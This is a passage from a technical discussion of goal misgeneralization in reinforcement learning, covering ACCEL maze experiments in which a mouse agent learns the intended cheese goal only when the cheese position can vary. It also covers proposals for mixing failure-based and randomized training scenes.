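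When α is zero, the formula gives zero for every k. In the maze experiments, ACCEL's usual edits could move walls and the mouse's starting place but not the cheese. When it started without any informative mazes, it could not learn the intended goal. A version whose edits could put the cheese anywhere did learn it, because someone had listed the cheese's position as something that could change. DFA's fixed concept list and a simulator's parameter list impose the same kind of limit. For a factor on neither list, the only protection is unplanned robustness, which both broad and targeted training sometimes provide.

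Majumdar and colleagues suggest extending the list in rounds by adding conditions similar to those where the policy is likely to fail. Kabir and colleagues propose mixing scenes based on known failures, such as several blocks of one colour, with broadly randomized ones, so that training still covers problems nobody has seen. They have not tested this mixture, but they describe a suitable way to do so, which is to give it and the existing schedule the same collection budget and compare the resulting policies on layouts absent from training.
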